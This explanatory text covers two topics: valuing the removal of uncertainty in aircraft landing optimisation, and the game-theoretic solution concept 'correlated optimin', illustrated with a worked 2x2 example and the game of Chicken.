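Learning more about the payoffs can be preferable to requiring more confidence. Im and colleagues estimate the value of removing the uncertainty from one inequality by multiplying the size of the uncertainty, the probability of the recommendation, and the amount by which the system's cost would fall if the inequality were slightly looser. In simulations with three queues of aircraft and two landing sites, they removed the uncertainty from five inequalities selected by this estimate. Under heavy congestion, the planned cost fell by about 4.5 percent, more than when they selected inequalities by uncertainty alone or by cost effect alone.

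*Correlated optimin* allows plans from which players would want to deviate. It rates a plan by the payoff each player is guaranteed if every other player either obeys or deviates in a way that would be profitable if everyone else obeyed. A plan is a correlated optimin if no other plan gives some player a higher guarantee without giving another player a lower one. Every finite game has such a plan. In a correlated equilibrium, each player's guarantee equals their expected payoff because nobody has a profitable deviation.

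The paper's example is this game:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

The game's only correlated equilibrium pays Row 1/2 and Column 2/3. Suppose the mediator instead recommends (top, right) with probability 9/30 and each of the other cells with probability 7/30. Row expects 8/15 and cannot gain by disobeying. Column expects 7/10, but he would gain 1/2 by playing right whenever he hears "left", so his correlated regret is 7/30, or about 0.23. If he does this, he always plays right. Row still gets 1 whenever she plays top, which happens with probability 16/30, so her expected payoff stays at 8/15. Column has a reason to disobey, but whether or not he does, both players expect more than in the correlated equilibrium.

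In Chicken, a much smaller regret can lead to a far larger loss for the other player. If the probability that both drivers stop is 0.501 instead of 0.5, each driver has a regret of only 0.002, but one who goes when told to stop cuts the other's payoff from about 5.25 to 1.50. The plan's safety depends on whether players would deviate for such a small gain.

The guarantees in a correlated optimin cover only the first round of deviations. In the paper's example, if Row learned that Column always plays right, she would always play top. Column would then get 0 and want to switch to left.
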